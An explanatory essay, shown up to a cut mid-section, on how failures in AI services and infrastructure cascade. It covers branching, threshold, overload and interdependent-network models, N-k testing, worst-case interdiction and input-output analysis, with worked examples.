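# Finding the points where an AI failure would spread fastest

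## What does it mean for an AI failure to cascade?

A cascade occurs when the failure of one part of a system causes other parts to fail. Engineers have long studied cascades in power grids, chemical plants and road networks. *Failure dependence and cascading failures* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites the Italian blackout of 2003, in which a problem at a single point spread until it affected about 56 million people. AI is now part of similar networks. Banks, hospitals and insurers send work to AI models that other companies run, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one of these models may affect a single customer for a minute, or it may reach many organisations before anyone can stop it.

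An AI incident is an event in which an AI system becomes unavailable, gives wrong output, changes its behaviour without notice or falls under an intruder's control, and harm follows or nearly follows. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Because the database depends on press coverage, it is a better guide to how incidents happen than to how often they happen.

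### From chips to customers

Several layers lie between a computer chip and the person who uses an AI product. The chips sit in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and network connections. Developers use the data centres to train and run base models, the large general-purpose models that underlie many products and adapted models. A business usually reaches a base model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Software firms build applications on top of the API, such as a tool that reads insurance claims. An insurer buys the tool, and its customers then depend on the tool to get their claims paid. A product's dependency chain is the series of services and software packages that must all work for the product to work. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, call a supplier "upstream" of those it serves.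 They distinguish a first-order dependency, on a direct supplier, from a second-order one, on the supplier's own suppliers. The insurer knows who sold it the claims tool but may not know whose model the tool uses.

A failure can spread through human decisions as well as machines. Lewis and Petit sort the dependencies between infrastructures into four classes. Physical dependencies carry goods such as power and water, cyber ones carry data, geographic ones arise because two facilities stand close together, and logical ones run mostly through decisions about staff and money. Researchers call a system sociotechnical when it depends on people and institutions as well as equipment to work. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats teams of people and AI as sociotechnical systems whose weaknesses are connected and can trigger one another.

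In a British case from Hoffmann's study, staff passed on a software fault. ETS, which provided an English test for immigrants, used voice-recognition software to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before a result was invalidated, which should have been a safeguard, but the reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

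Rules can also spread a fault. Many US states require doctors to check NarxCare, a program that includes an automatic overdose-risk score, before they prescribe controlled drugs. Doctors who are afraid of losing their licences rely heavily on the score, and some patients with a legitimate need go without medication. A contract can have a similar effect if it ties a firm to one supplier or leaves nobody on duty with the authority to switch a service off.

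### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is an outage, in which requests to the model return errors or nothing, and everyone notices. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes how several insurers could all pay claims late if they use the same company's model to interpret claim documents and it becomes unavailable.

Wrong output is harder to spot than an outage because the system keeps running. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and Hoffmann reports that it made incorrect calculations for more than 19% of the programme's beneficiaries. People complained for a long time, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

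A model's behaviour can also change without notice. When a provider replaces or adjusts the model behind an API, the customer's software still runs, but on a model the customer has not tested. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems that act on their own, highlights a related problem, which is that the risks of many businesses shift at once when a provider abruptly withdraws a widely used model.

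Finally, someone may take over the system. An intruder who controls what a model produces, or how it uses its access to other systems, can imitate any of the other failures. Hoffmann notes that some attacks aim to corrupt a model's performance and others to halt it, though most of the attacks in the database took place in experiments and caused no real-world harm.

These differences determine which safeguard helps. A second copy of the same model will take over if a server breaks, but it will repeat the first copy's wrong answers.

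### Common causes and cascades

Suppose a bank buys services from three suppliers. One screens payments for fraud, another answers customers' questions, and the third reads loan documents. All three services use the same base model, so if the model goes down, they all stop.

So far, the suppliers have stopped together because they all depend on the same supplier. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a flaw or a supplier. It is not a cascade, because none of the suppliers caused another to fail. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* makes the point for insurers that using several vendors gives no diversification against a fault in the model they all rely on. The bank may have thought that its three contracts spread its risk, and it could not easily have known otherwise. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a single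 firm cannot see this kind of shared dependency on its own.

By half past nine, the customer-service supplier has carried out a failover, a switch to a backup when the main service fails, and is sending its requests to a second model provider. Hundreds of other firms do the same. The second provider's servers overload and stop, so a travel agency that never used the first model loses its booking assistant. Meanwhile, unscreened payments pile up at the bank, and a builder waiting for one of them cannot pay for a delivery of timber. The event is now a cascade, because one failure has caused another, twice over.

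The overloaded backup is a standard pattern. Zhao and colleagues distinguish failures that directly damage a neighbouring component from failures that shift work onto the components still running, which then wear out or fail under the extra load. In *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, Dobson characterises a cascade by the way failures accumulate, with each one weakening the system and making the next more likely.

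The number of joint failures does not show whether they came from a shared cause or from one failure triggering another. *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, by Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, gives an example with two components, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 hours. In one version, a tenth of the failures have a shared cause that strikes both components. In the other, a failure of the first component brings down the second with a probability of one in ten. Both versions produce double failures at a rate of 0.1 × 0.001 per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. The cause still matters, because the first system needs more varied components and the second needs a barrier between its components.

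Correlated failures do not prove a cascade. When twenty AI products go down in the same minute, the timing first suggests a common cause. To show a cascade, an investigator has to establish the order of events, a path from the earlier failure to the later one, and some reason to think the second component would have kept working if the first had. A known dependence is not enough, since, as Zhao and colleagues point out, components can depend on each other for years without a chain reaction.

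Such coincidences are most likely in a monoculture, where many users rely on the same or very similar models, so their errors coincide. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and security in critical infrastructure, describes shared models as a more intense form of an old risk, not a new kind of risk.

The reach of a failure is the number of people, organisations or components it affects. A chokepoint is a part of a system that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. Popularity alone does not make a model a chokepoint. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* states that most application developers keep a backup ready with a different provider. If so, an outage at one provider would stop fewer products than that provider's market share suggests, provided the backups can handle the load. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a small disruption in a critical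 service can matter more than a large failure in an isolated one. Engineers who simulate many cascades also look for a vulnerable set, the components that fail repeatedly across the simulations regardless of where the failure starts.

### Coupling and speed

The best-known account of why some systems let failures spread is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its central term is tight coupling, borrowed from mechanics, which means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Spare staff and supplies are scarce, and the only substitutes are those that designers provided beforehand. In a loosely coupled system,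 people can improvise. A bank that uses a model overnight to sort its letters is loosely coupled to it, because the letters can wait and clerks can sort them. The bank would be tightly coupled to the same model if it used it to approve card payments while customers stood at the till.

Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity, by which he meant the capacity of a system's parts to interact in unexpected ways. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* contrasts a dam with a university. A dam is easy to understand but tightly coupled, so when one part breaks, others fail too. A university is complex, but its parts are loosely coupled enough that another teacher can fill in for an absent one. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, each of which the staff could easily have handled alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading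 readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

Perrow concluded from this that accidents are inevitable in such systems, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous ones. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his two dimensions but reject his conclusion. They argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a controller who makes a mistake usually has time to correct it.

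This criticism seems right, and Perrow's later work partly supports it. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) credits modular design with keeping failures local. He also attributes the Fukushima disaster to managers who ignored warnings, and says complexity and coupling contributed to it but did not cause it. Coupling helps explain how a failure spreads, which is a separate question from why it started.

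How tight is too tight depends on the people in charge. A failure outruns its operators when this holds:

time to spread < time to detect + time to decide + time to act

A failure in software can spread very quickly, leaving people little time to respond. *SoK* warns that links between programs may operate on timescales that human oversight cannot match. Car accidents show how short the response time can be, although a single crash is not a cascade. Hoffmann reports that US safety investigators found many accidents in which a driver-assistance system handed control to the driver less than one second before impact.

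The test compares two durations, so even a slow failure can spread faster than its operators respond. The Arkansas benefits algorithm harmed people slowly, but detection was slower still. Decision time can also account for most of the delay. At Three Mile Island the alarms were plain from the start, but about two hours passed before a newcomer to the control room saw what others had missed, and over half the core eventually melted. A circuit breaker, a rule or device that halts activity automatically when a limit is crossed, can shorten the response. It removes the time needed for a human decision but relies on a limit that someone chose in advance.

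### Harm that jumps

Some harm grows in proportion to the fault. If a translation tool makes mistakes in 2% of sentences instead of 1%, its users have roughly twice as much to correct. Discontinuous harm jumps once the fault crosses a limit. An hour without payment screening in the morning would cause the invented bank some delay and overtime. The same hour just before the last payment run on a Friday could leave thousands of people without wages until Monday. A smooth rise in harm is as bad for the operators as a true discontinuity if it is steep enough, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that several changes can combine to produce such a rise.

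How far a failure spreads often depends on conditions outside the system that failed. Perrow's encyclopedia article puts the deaths from the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, at between 4,000 and 10,000. The US government later calculated that American plants had had 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential in 20 years. None led to a disaster on that scale because other necessary conditions were missing, such as the wrong wind or an unwarned population nearby. A run of minor AI incidents therefore offers limited reassurance, since some may have stayed minor only because of the time of day they happened.

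## When does a small failure become a system-wide one?

Most failures in a large system stay small, but some that look the same at the start spread to nearly all of it. Researchers study what makes the difference using simplified networks of nodes and links. A node can stand for a server, a firm or a power station, and a link means that the state of one node affects another. Four mathematical models have shaped this work. Each describes a different way one failure can cause the next, and each fits some kinds of dependence on AI better than others.

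### Branching

The simplest model ignores the shape of the network and keeps one number, R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Epidemiologists use the same number for infections. One initial failure causes R others on average, those cause R × R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

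When R is close to 1, a small change in it greatly changes the expected number of failures. An R of 0.5 gives 2 failures, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100. If all we know is that R is between 0.85 and 0.95, the expected number could be anywhere from about 7 to 20.

Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) assumes that the number of failures each failure directly causes has a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare, independent events. A failure then causes no others with probability e^(−R). At R = 0.9, 41% of incidents end with the first failure, while a few very large cascades raise the average to 10. At R = 1, the probability of a cascade of r failures falls in proportion to r^(−3/2), slowly enough that the average size is infinite.

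When R is above 1, a cascade can grow without limit, but it often dies out first. The probability s that it doesn't die out satisfies s = 1 − e^(−Rs). For R = 1.1, s is about 18%, so about 82% of cascades die out. Five incidents in a row would then be harmless more than a third of the time.

Power companies keep records good enough to measure R. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, grouped ten years of line outages at a North American utility into cascades by their timing. The 6,254 outages that began cascades led to 1,143 in the next stage, an R of 0.18. In later stages R rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, then levelled off at around 0.75. The overall average was 0.29, which implies a mean total of only 1.4 outages per initial outage. But once a cascade was well under way, each new outage would lead, on average, to about three more in later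 stages. A constant R would therefore be a poor guide to long cascades, which matter most.

Even a measured R can mislead, because records of when failures happened don't show whether one caused another or both had a common cause. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) reported an R of 0.55 for cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 for the rest. A storm can bring down several lines independently within an hour, so some of that difference is probably not due to spread.

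Counting only one kind of failure causes the opposite error, an R that is too low. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) replaces the single R with a table that has an entry for each pair of failure types. Suppose each software fault causes on average 0.5 further software faults and 0.6 overloads, and each overload causes 0.5 further overloads and 0.6 software faults. Each failure then causes 1.1 others on average, which puts the system past the critical point, but a software team that counted only its own faults would find an R of 0.5 and think the system was safe.

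The closest AI counterpart is a group of agents, programs built on AI models that carry out tasks and hand their results to one another. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent typically accepts a flawed result from another agent and builds on it, where a human colleague might have questioned it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of such errors in rounds. In each round an error passes along a link at a rate β, and mistaken agents recover at a rate δ. While few agents are mistaken, the error grows if

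β × ρ > δ

Here ρ, the spectral radius, measures how densely the agents are linked. If every agent reads the messages of the same number of others, ρ is that number. Suppose β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. Among five agents who all read each other's messages, ρ is 4, so βρ is 0.4, which is more than δ, and the error spreads. If the same five sit in a ring and read only their two neighbours, ρ is 2, so βρ is 0.2 and the error dies out. The experiments in *From Spark to Fire* broadly fit this pattern. Errors soon reached nearly all agents in densely linked groups and in groups built around a hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones.

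Two assumptions of the branching model are doubtful here. It treats failures as independent, but agents that run on the same base model may share its blind spots, so an agent checking a result can miss an error for the same reason another agent made it. The branching model also usually starts with a single failure, but *The AI Resilience Gap* points out that a faulty AI model affects every firm using it at once. With M initial failures, the expected total becomes M/(1 − R). If a fault in a base model stops 1,000 firms at once and R is 0.5, the expected total is 2,000, and barriers between firms could prevent only the 1,000 failures that spread from the initial ones.

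### Thresholds

In the branching model, each failed neighbour affects a node independently of the others. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies nodes that respond to their neighbours jointly, so that a node fails once a set share of its neighbours, φ, has failed. Watts meant the model to cover fads and new technologies as well as breakdowns, since people often wait to see what others do.

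Suppose a node fails when at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have failed, and φ is 0.18. One failed neighbour is then enough to make a node with five neighbours fail (20%), but not a node with six (about 17%). In general, a single failed neighbour makes a node fail if that node has at most 1/φ neighbours. For one failure to spread widely, these nodes have to be connected to each other across the network.

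Watts's condition for this amounts to another calculation of R. Let z be the average number of neighbours and p_k the share of nodes that have exactly k. A well-connected node sits at the end of many links, so a randomly chosen link leads to a node with k neighbours with probability k × p_k / z. If that node topples, it exposes its other k − 1 neighbours. Adding up over the nodes that one failure can topple gives

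R = (1/z) × Σ k(k − 1)p_k, for all k up to 1/φ

A single failure can start a large cascade when R, the average number of further nodes that each failed node topples early on, is above 1. In a random network where a node fails once a fraction φ = 0.18 of its neighbours have failed, R is about 1.9 if nodes have three neighbours on average, 0.9 if they have six and 0.1 if they have ten. Adding links gives a failure more routes to spread but leaves fewer nodes that one failed neighbour can topple, and beyond a certain density the second effect outweighs the first. Large cascades are possible in this network only when the average number of neighbours is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range, the network is too fragmented for a failure to travel far. In epidemic models, by contrast, extra links only make it easier for a disease to spread.

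Near the upper edge of this range, system-wide failures are rare and hard to predict. Watts simulated networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 neighbours, slightly beyond the theoretical limit, where cascades can still happen because the network is small. In 1,000 trials, almost every failure died out close to where it began, but one brought down the entire network. Its starting point was not distinctive. The failure first spread through the easily toppled nodes, which left the sturdier ones with several failed neighbours each, and they fell too. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports similar occasional collapses from a single failure in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, well inside the range of densities and thresholds for which the theory predicts none.

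Dense networks resist small shocks but not necessarily large ones. If every node has 20 neighbours and φ stays at 0.18, a node fails once four of its neighbours have failed. A single failure therefore doesn't spread. But if a fifth of all nodes fail at once, about 59% of the others lose at least four neighbours and fail in the next step.

A firm that uses several AI services and can cope with losing some of them is in a similar position. For example, a bank might get fraud warnings from ten suppliers and have to stop payments if two of them stop sending warnings. The threshold model also fits decisions, such as a firm's decision to switch off an AI tool after enough of its competitors have done so. In this model, adding suppliers looks like good protection.

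That holds only if the suppliers do not share a base model, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies hold about 80% of the market for base models. Watts's model also gives every neighbour equal weight, while many AI products depend so heavily on one base model that losing it is enough to make them fail. Watts's main results are also for random networks without dominant hubs. Watts found that networks with a few very well-connected nodes are more stable against random failures. But where large cascades are possible, those nodes are far more likely than average ones to trigger one.

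### Overload

A failed node may also leave behind work that others have to do. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, published the standard version of this model in 2002. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them. A node's load, L, is the number of these routes that use it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + a) × L

where a is the spare capacity, so a = 0.2 means 20% more than the node normally needs. After a node fails, traffic takes the shortest remaining routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails as well, the traffic moves again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

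In a ring of seven nodes, each node lies on nine of the 21 shortest routes between pairs, including those that begin or end there. With a = 0.2, each node has a capacity of 10.8 routes. If one node fails, the ring becomes a line of six, and traffic that used to pass through the failed node has to go through the middle of the line. The two middle nodes then carry 11 routes each, which exceeds their capacity, so both fail and leave four working nodes in two isolated pairs. With a = 0.25, their capacity would be 11.25 and neither would fail.

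A ring is unusually fragile because it offers only one detour. In larger networks, Motter and Lai found that the outcome depends mainly on how unevenly the load is spread and which node fails first. They simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. When a randomly chosen node failed, the network usually stayed almost whole. When each node could handle 20% more than its normal load (a = 0.2), the failure of one of the most heavily loaded nodes caused more than 3,000 others to fail or be cut off. Even when every node could handle twice its normal load (a = 1), such a failure shrank the largest connected part by more than a fifth. Networks in which every node had exactly three links had no cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

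The size of a cascade also depends on whether overloaded parts fail together or one at a time. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) compared the two cases in simulated grids and in Motter and Lai's model. The largest cascades were much smaller when only the most overloaded part failed and the flows adjusted before the next failure, because the adjustment sometimes relieved a part before it broke. Motter's *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* showed that deliberately removing some well-chosen nodes immediately after the first failure drastically reduces the damage.

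This model best describes customers who move to a rival AI service when their own goes down, and its lesson about uneven loads applies directly. Suppose one provider handles 50 units of work and five smaller ones handle 10 each, and every provider has room for 20% more. If a small provider fails and the others share its work equally, each takes on 2 more units, which all of them can handle. If the large provider fails, each small one receives 10 more units but has room for only 2, so all five fail.

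Several of the other assumptions fit AI services badly. Customers do not choose a provider by the shortest route, though this may matter little, since Kornbluth and colleagues found that the exact rule for moving the load mattered less than spare capacity, the shape of the network and the order of failures. A larger problem is that in Motter and Lai's model, overloaded nodes fail permanently and all the remaining traffic must be rerouted. An overloaded AI service can slow down or turn away some requests, and many requests can wait until the next day. These differences make the model too pessimistic. But the model also leaves out the extra work created when software automatically repeats failed requests.

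### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need a communications network for their control systems, and the communications network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models what happens when two networks depend on each other in this way. Each node in network A has one partner in network B. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected part of its own network.

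The cascade starts when a random share of the nodes in A fails, leaving a share p, and the partners of the failed nodes in B fail with them. The losses cut some of A's surviving nodes off from its main part. Those nodes fail too, along with their partners in B. Because B has different links, other nodes there lose their connection and fail, which takes out their partners in A. If the nodes have four links on average and p is 61%, the working share falls to 54%, then 45%, 41% and 39%. The losses slow down as the share approaches 31%, then speed up again until practically nothing is left.

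The end state follows from a short equation. Start with a single random network whose nodes have k links on average, and let P be the share of nodes still in its main connected part at the end. A node belongs to this part if it survived the initial loss, which has probability p, and at least one of its links leads there. The number of such links is on average kP, and the probability of having none is e^(−kP). So for a single network

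P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

With two interdependent networks, a node needs a link to the surviving part in A, and its partner needs one in B. The two sets of links are independent, so the second probability enters twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The square is what makes the collapse abrupt. To see why, write x for kP and rearrange both equations:

single network: pk = x/(1 − e^(−x))

two networks: pk = x/(1 − e^(−x))²

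In the single network, the right-hand side falls towards 1 as x falls towards zero. As damage increases and p approaches 1/k, the surviving part therefore shrinks smoothly to nothing. For two networks, the right-hand side is large when x is very small and large again when x is big, with a lowest point in between. Setting its derivative to zero gives e^x = 1 + 2x, which holds at x = 1.2564. Putting this value back into the formula gives 2.4554. If pk is below 2.4554, no positive x satisfies the equation, and the only solution left is P = 0. The critical point is thus

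p = 2.4554/k

and at that point P drops from 1.2564/k to zero without passing through the values in between. This is what mathematicians mean by a discontinuous collapse. A small surviving part cannot exist because it could not support itself. Suppose it held 1% of the nodes and k were 4. About 4% of nodes would have a link to it in one network, but only about 0.16% would have one in both.

The two equations give these results for networks with four links per node:

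| Nodes left after the initial loss | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The two columns are close at 80%, so a test with moderate damage would hardly reveal the dependence. Between 62% and 61%, the single network loses about one node in a hundred, while the interdependent pair loses everything it had left.

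The jump is sharp only in an infinitely large network. In a finite one, the outcome depends on chance within a narrow range around the critical point, and this range shrinks as the network grows. Buldyrev and colleagues ran simulations with 128,000 nodes just below the critical point, and some runs settled with a large working part while others, with the same settings, broke up completely. They also found that hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, lose their advantage when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may have a poorly connected partner in the other and fail with it.

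A collapse is abrupt in this sense if the final damage jumps as the initial damage increases, however long the cascade takes. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, studied a grid-like network in which nodes also depend on partners elsewhere. When the partners could be anywhere in the network, each failure at the critical point caused on average about one more, as in the branching model with R = 1. The cascade then continued slowly for a number of steps that grew with the cube root of the network's size, so this slow stage lasts ten times longer in a network 1,000 times larger. *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) reports abrupt changes with similar long-lived intermediate states in a laboratory experiment on superconductors, where heat provides the second kind of dependence.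 Such a delay could give operators time to step in, if they recognise the slow trickle of failures as the start of a collapse.

Reducing how many nodes depend on the other network can prevent a sudden collapse. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let some nodes work without a partner. If every node in B depends on A, but fewer than about 21% of the nodes in A depend on B, the main part of B shrinks gradually to zero as the initial damage grows, even though failures still pass back and forth. This result holds for random networks with enough links, but *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) shows that when both networks are lattices, where nodes connect only to those nearby, any amount of mutual dependence makes the collapse abrupt. Power grids, whose lines mostly join places near each other, may be closer to a lattice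 than to a random network, so the 21% figure is not a reliable safety margin for them.

The AI counterpart is a loop in which AI services and infrastructure depend on each other. A data centre needs electricity, and a grid operator might use a model running in that data centre to forecast demand or direct repairs. A cloud company might use an AI model to diagnose faults in the servers that host the model. Much of today's dependence on AI runs in only one direction. For example, an insurer's claims tool stops working when its base model fails, but the base model can run without the insurer. In Parshani and colleagues' mathematical model, one-way dependence between random networks produces no abrupt jump in the size of the failure.

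Where a loop does exist, the model overstates some of the danger. Its nodes fail at once when they lose their supply, whereas batteries and generators keep a data centre running for a while after a power failure. Grid operators may also have older forecasting methods to fall back on. The rule that a node must belong to the main connected part makes sense for a power line or a telephone exchange, but a hospital's AI tool can work even if it cannot reach most other hospitals. The model understates the danger by assuming that each node has one randomly chosen partner, since a single data centre may serve many parts of a grid, which would all lose it together.

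## How do engineers find the parts whose failure spreads?

A network can be close to collapse without any sign of which part would bring it down. Operators of power grids and pipelines need to know which line or pump to reinforce, and engineers have several ways to find out. The simplest is to remove one part at a time from a computer model. Other methods search for the worst combination of failures, follow losses from one industry to another, or simulate hundreds of thousands of cascades. More powerful methods usually need more data.

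### Removing one part at a time

Under the N-1 rule, a system of N components must still meet all demand after losing any one of them. To test a power grid, engineers remove one line from the model, recalculate how electricity would flow and check that no remaining line exceeds its limit. Then they put the line back and remove the next. According to *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006), a grid operator may run such calculations thousands of times a day.

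A grid can pass this test and still fail if it loses two components. Suppose three lines share a load of 120 units and each can carry 60. If one fails, the other two carry 60 each, which is exactly their limit. If a second fails, the last line would have to carry 120, so it fails too. A single storm can cause both losses if the two lines hang from the same towers, even though they count as two components.

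Engineers call a test of k simultaneous losses an N-k test. The number of combinations grows very quickly with k. For a system of 1,000 components, and a computer that needs a thousandth of a second per test, the figures are:

| Simultaneous losses | Combinations to test | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 2 | 499,500 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | about 166 million | 46 hours |
| 4 | about 41 billion | 1.3 years |

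Real grids are much larger. With 100,000 lines, there are about 167 trillion sets of three, and checking them all would take the same computer over 5,000 years. Even then, the results would hold for only one pattern of supply and demand.

### Searching for the worst combination

Engineers can instead search directly for the combination that does the most harm. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, set this up as a contest. An imaginary attacker disables a limited number of components. The grid operator then makes the best of what is left by rerouting power, using other generators and, if nothing else works, cutting off some customers. In symbols, the problem is

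max over x of [ min over y of cost(x, y) ]

where x is the set of lost components and y stands for the operator's decisions. The minimum is nested inside the maximum because a component is not critical if the operator can easily do without it.

This can give different answers from an N-1 test because the most critical single line may not be in the worst pair. In a small example, lines A and B both run to a large town that uses 50 units of power, and either line can carry all of it. Line C is the only supply of a small town that uses 30. If one line fails, the worst loss is C, which cuts off 30 units, while losing A or B cuts off nothing. If two lines fail, the worst loss is A and B together, which cuts off 50.

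Brown and colleagues object to ranked lists of critical assets because a planner who works down a list only adds to earlier choices, while the best three assets to protect may include neither of the best two. Their example is a town choosing where to keep its bomb-disposal truck. With money for one garage, it would choose the most central site, but with money for two garages and two trucks, it would choose two other sites.

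Choosing what to protect adds a third level to the problem. The planner picks some components to protect, the attacker picks the worst of the remaining losses, and the operator responds. Suppose the planner in the two-town example can protect one line and expects to lose two. Protecting A reduces the worst case to 30, while protecting C, which seems the natural choice, leaves it at 50 because A and B are still exposed.

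Brown and colleagues found the same effect in a hypothetical 69-line grid that engineers use for testing. They assumed that a planner could protect eight lines and an attacker could disable four. With no protection, the most damaging attack cost about $915,000 an hour. A common-sense plan protected the four lines disabled in that attack, then chose the other four as well as possible. It reduced the worst case to about $538,000 an hour. The best plan protected only two of the original four lines and reduced the worst case to about $421,000, so the worst case under the common-sense plan cost almost 28% more.

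These papers deal with terrorism, but their results are also useful for accidents. If the model is right, an accident that disables four components cannot do more harm than the worst set of four. The search does not consider probability, so the worst set may be one that would almost never fail by accident. It also requires a complete description of the system. The method of Salmeron and colleagues used shortcuts to avoid checking every combination, so it could not guarantee finding the worst one. *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (2009), by the same researchers, extended the approach to large grids.

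More seriously for cascades, the 2004 model ignores any chain of outages immediately after the first losses and starts counting once the operator has restored the undamaged equipment. It is therefore good at finding chokepoints, whose loss the operator cannot work around. It may miss a line that matters little in itself but overloads several others when it fails. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015), in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, also judge the loss of components by how well an operator can still run the system. This is a sensible measure of lasting harm, but it is less suited to failures that spread before the operator can respond.

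### Following losses from one sector to another

The methods above look at individual components. Governments also want to know how trouble in one industry affects others, and for this engineers adapted a tool from economics. In the input-output model of the economist Wassily Leontief, each industry's output depends on what other industries buy from it. In 2001, Haimes and Jiang turned this into a model of failures in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, defines a sector's inoperability as the share of its planned production that it fails to deliver. The equation is

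q = A\*q + c\*

Here q lists the inoperability of every sector, c\* is the initial damage, and A\* is a table of how strongly a loss in each sector affects the others.

In an example with invented numbers, each 1% drop in electricity output reduces telecommunications output by 0.5%, and each 1% drop in telecommunications output reduces electricity output by 0.2%. If a fault cuts electricity output by 10%, telecommunications loses 5%, which cuts electricity by another 1%, which cuts telecommunications by another 0.5%, and so on in ever smaller steps. The losses settle at 11.1% for electricity and 5.6% for telecommunications. If the same 10% fault starts in telecommunications, they settle at 11.1% for telecommunications and only 2.2% for electricity. Analysts can repeat this calculation for every sector to see where an equal fault would spread most.

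The ranking depends on how losses are measured. In a case study of a large power failure, Haimes found that coal and rail transport were among the sectors that lost the largest share of their output, while real estate and retail were among those that lost the most money.

The model's great advantage is that the US government already publishes the data it needs, for nearly 500 sectors. But because these data record sales, the model calculates losses that travel from customers to their suppliers. For example, if a coal mine sells 60% of its output to power stations and they halve their production, the model cuts the mine's output by 30% because the mine has lost those orders. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (2025) uses the same formulas and therefore describes its results as upstream losses.

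An AI outage does most of its harm in the opposite direction, from the supplier to the customer. Sales figures would also understate the harm, since a firm might spend a thousandth of its budget on an AI model and be unable to work without it. Engineers can instead fill the table with estimates of how much each system needs the others to function, as in the two-sector example. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) does this for an electric network and a water network that serve three buildings. Each entry in its table represents the probability that one network's failure passes to another. Nobody publishes such numbers every year, so this method is much less convenient than using sales figures.

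Some economists doubt that the model adds anything to Leontief's. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) reports Dietzenbacher and Miller's argument that inoperability is just Leontief's loss of output divided by normal output. The argument seems correct, but it doesn't make the model's results wrong. The limits Haimes lists matter more in practice. The model is linear, so twice the damage always causes twice the loss, and it cannot produce the abrupt collapses seen in interdependent networks. It also doesn't account for customers switching to substitutes. More elaborate models of the whole economy can include both effects.

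### Simulating hundreds of thousands of cascades

The most detailed evidence about where cascades spread comes from a study of the power grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) studied 46 snapshots of this grid from 2008 to 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand. Each snapshot gave the layout of part of the grid, the capacity of its lines, and the supply and demand at each point.

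Each of the roughly half a million runs began with the loss of three randomly chosen lines. The program calculated how the power flows would change and how fast the overloaded lines would heat up. It then shut down the first line to reach its temperature limit, as a protective device would, and recalculated the flows. If the grid had split into separate pieces, the program adjusted the generators in each piece, or cut some demand, until supply and demand matched. A run ended when no line was overloaded.

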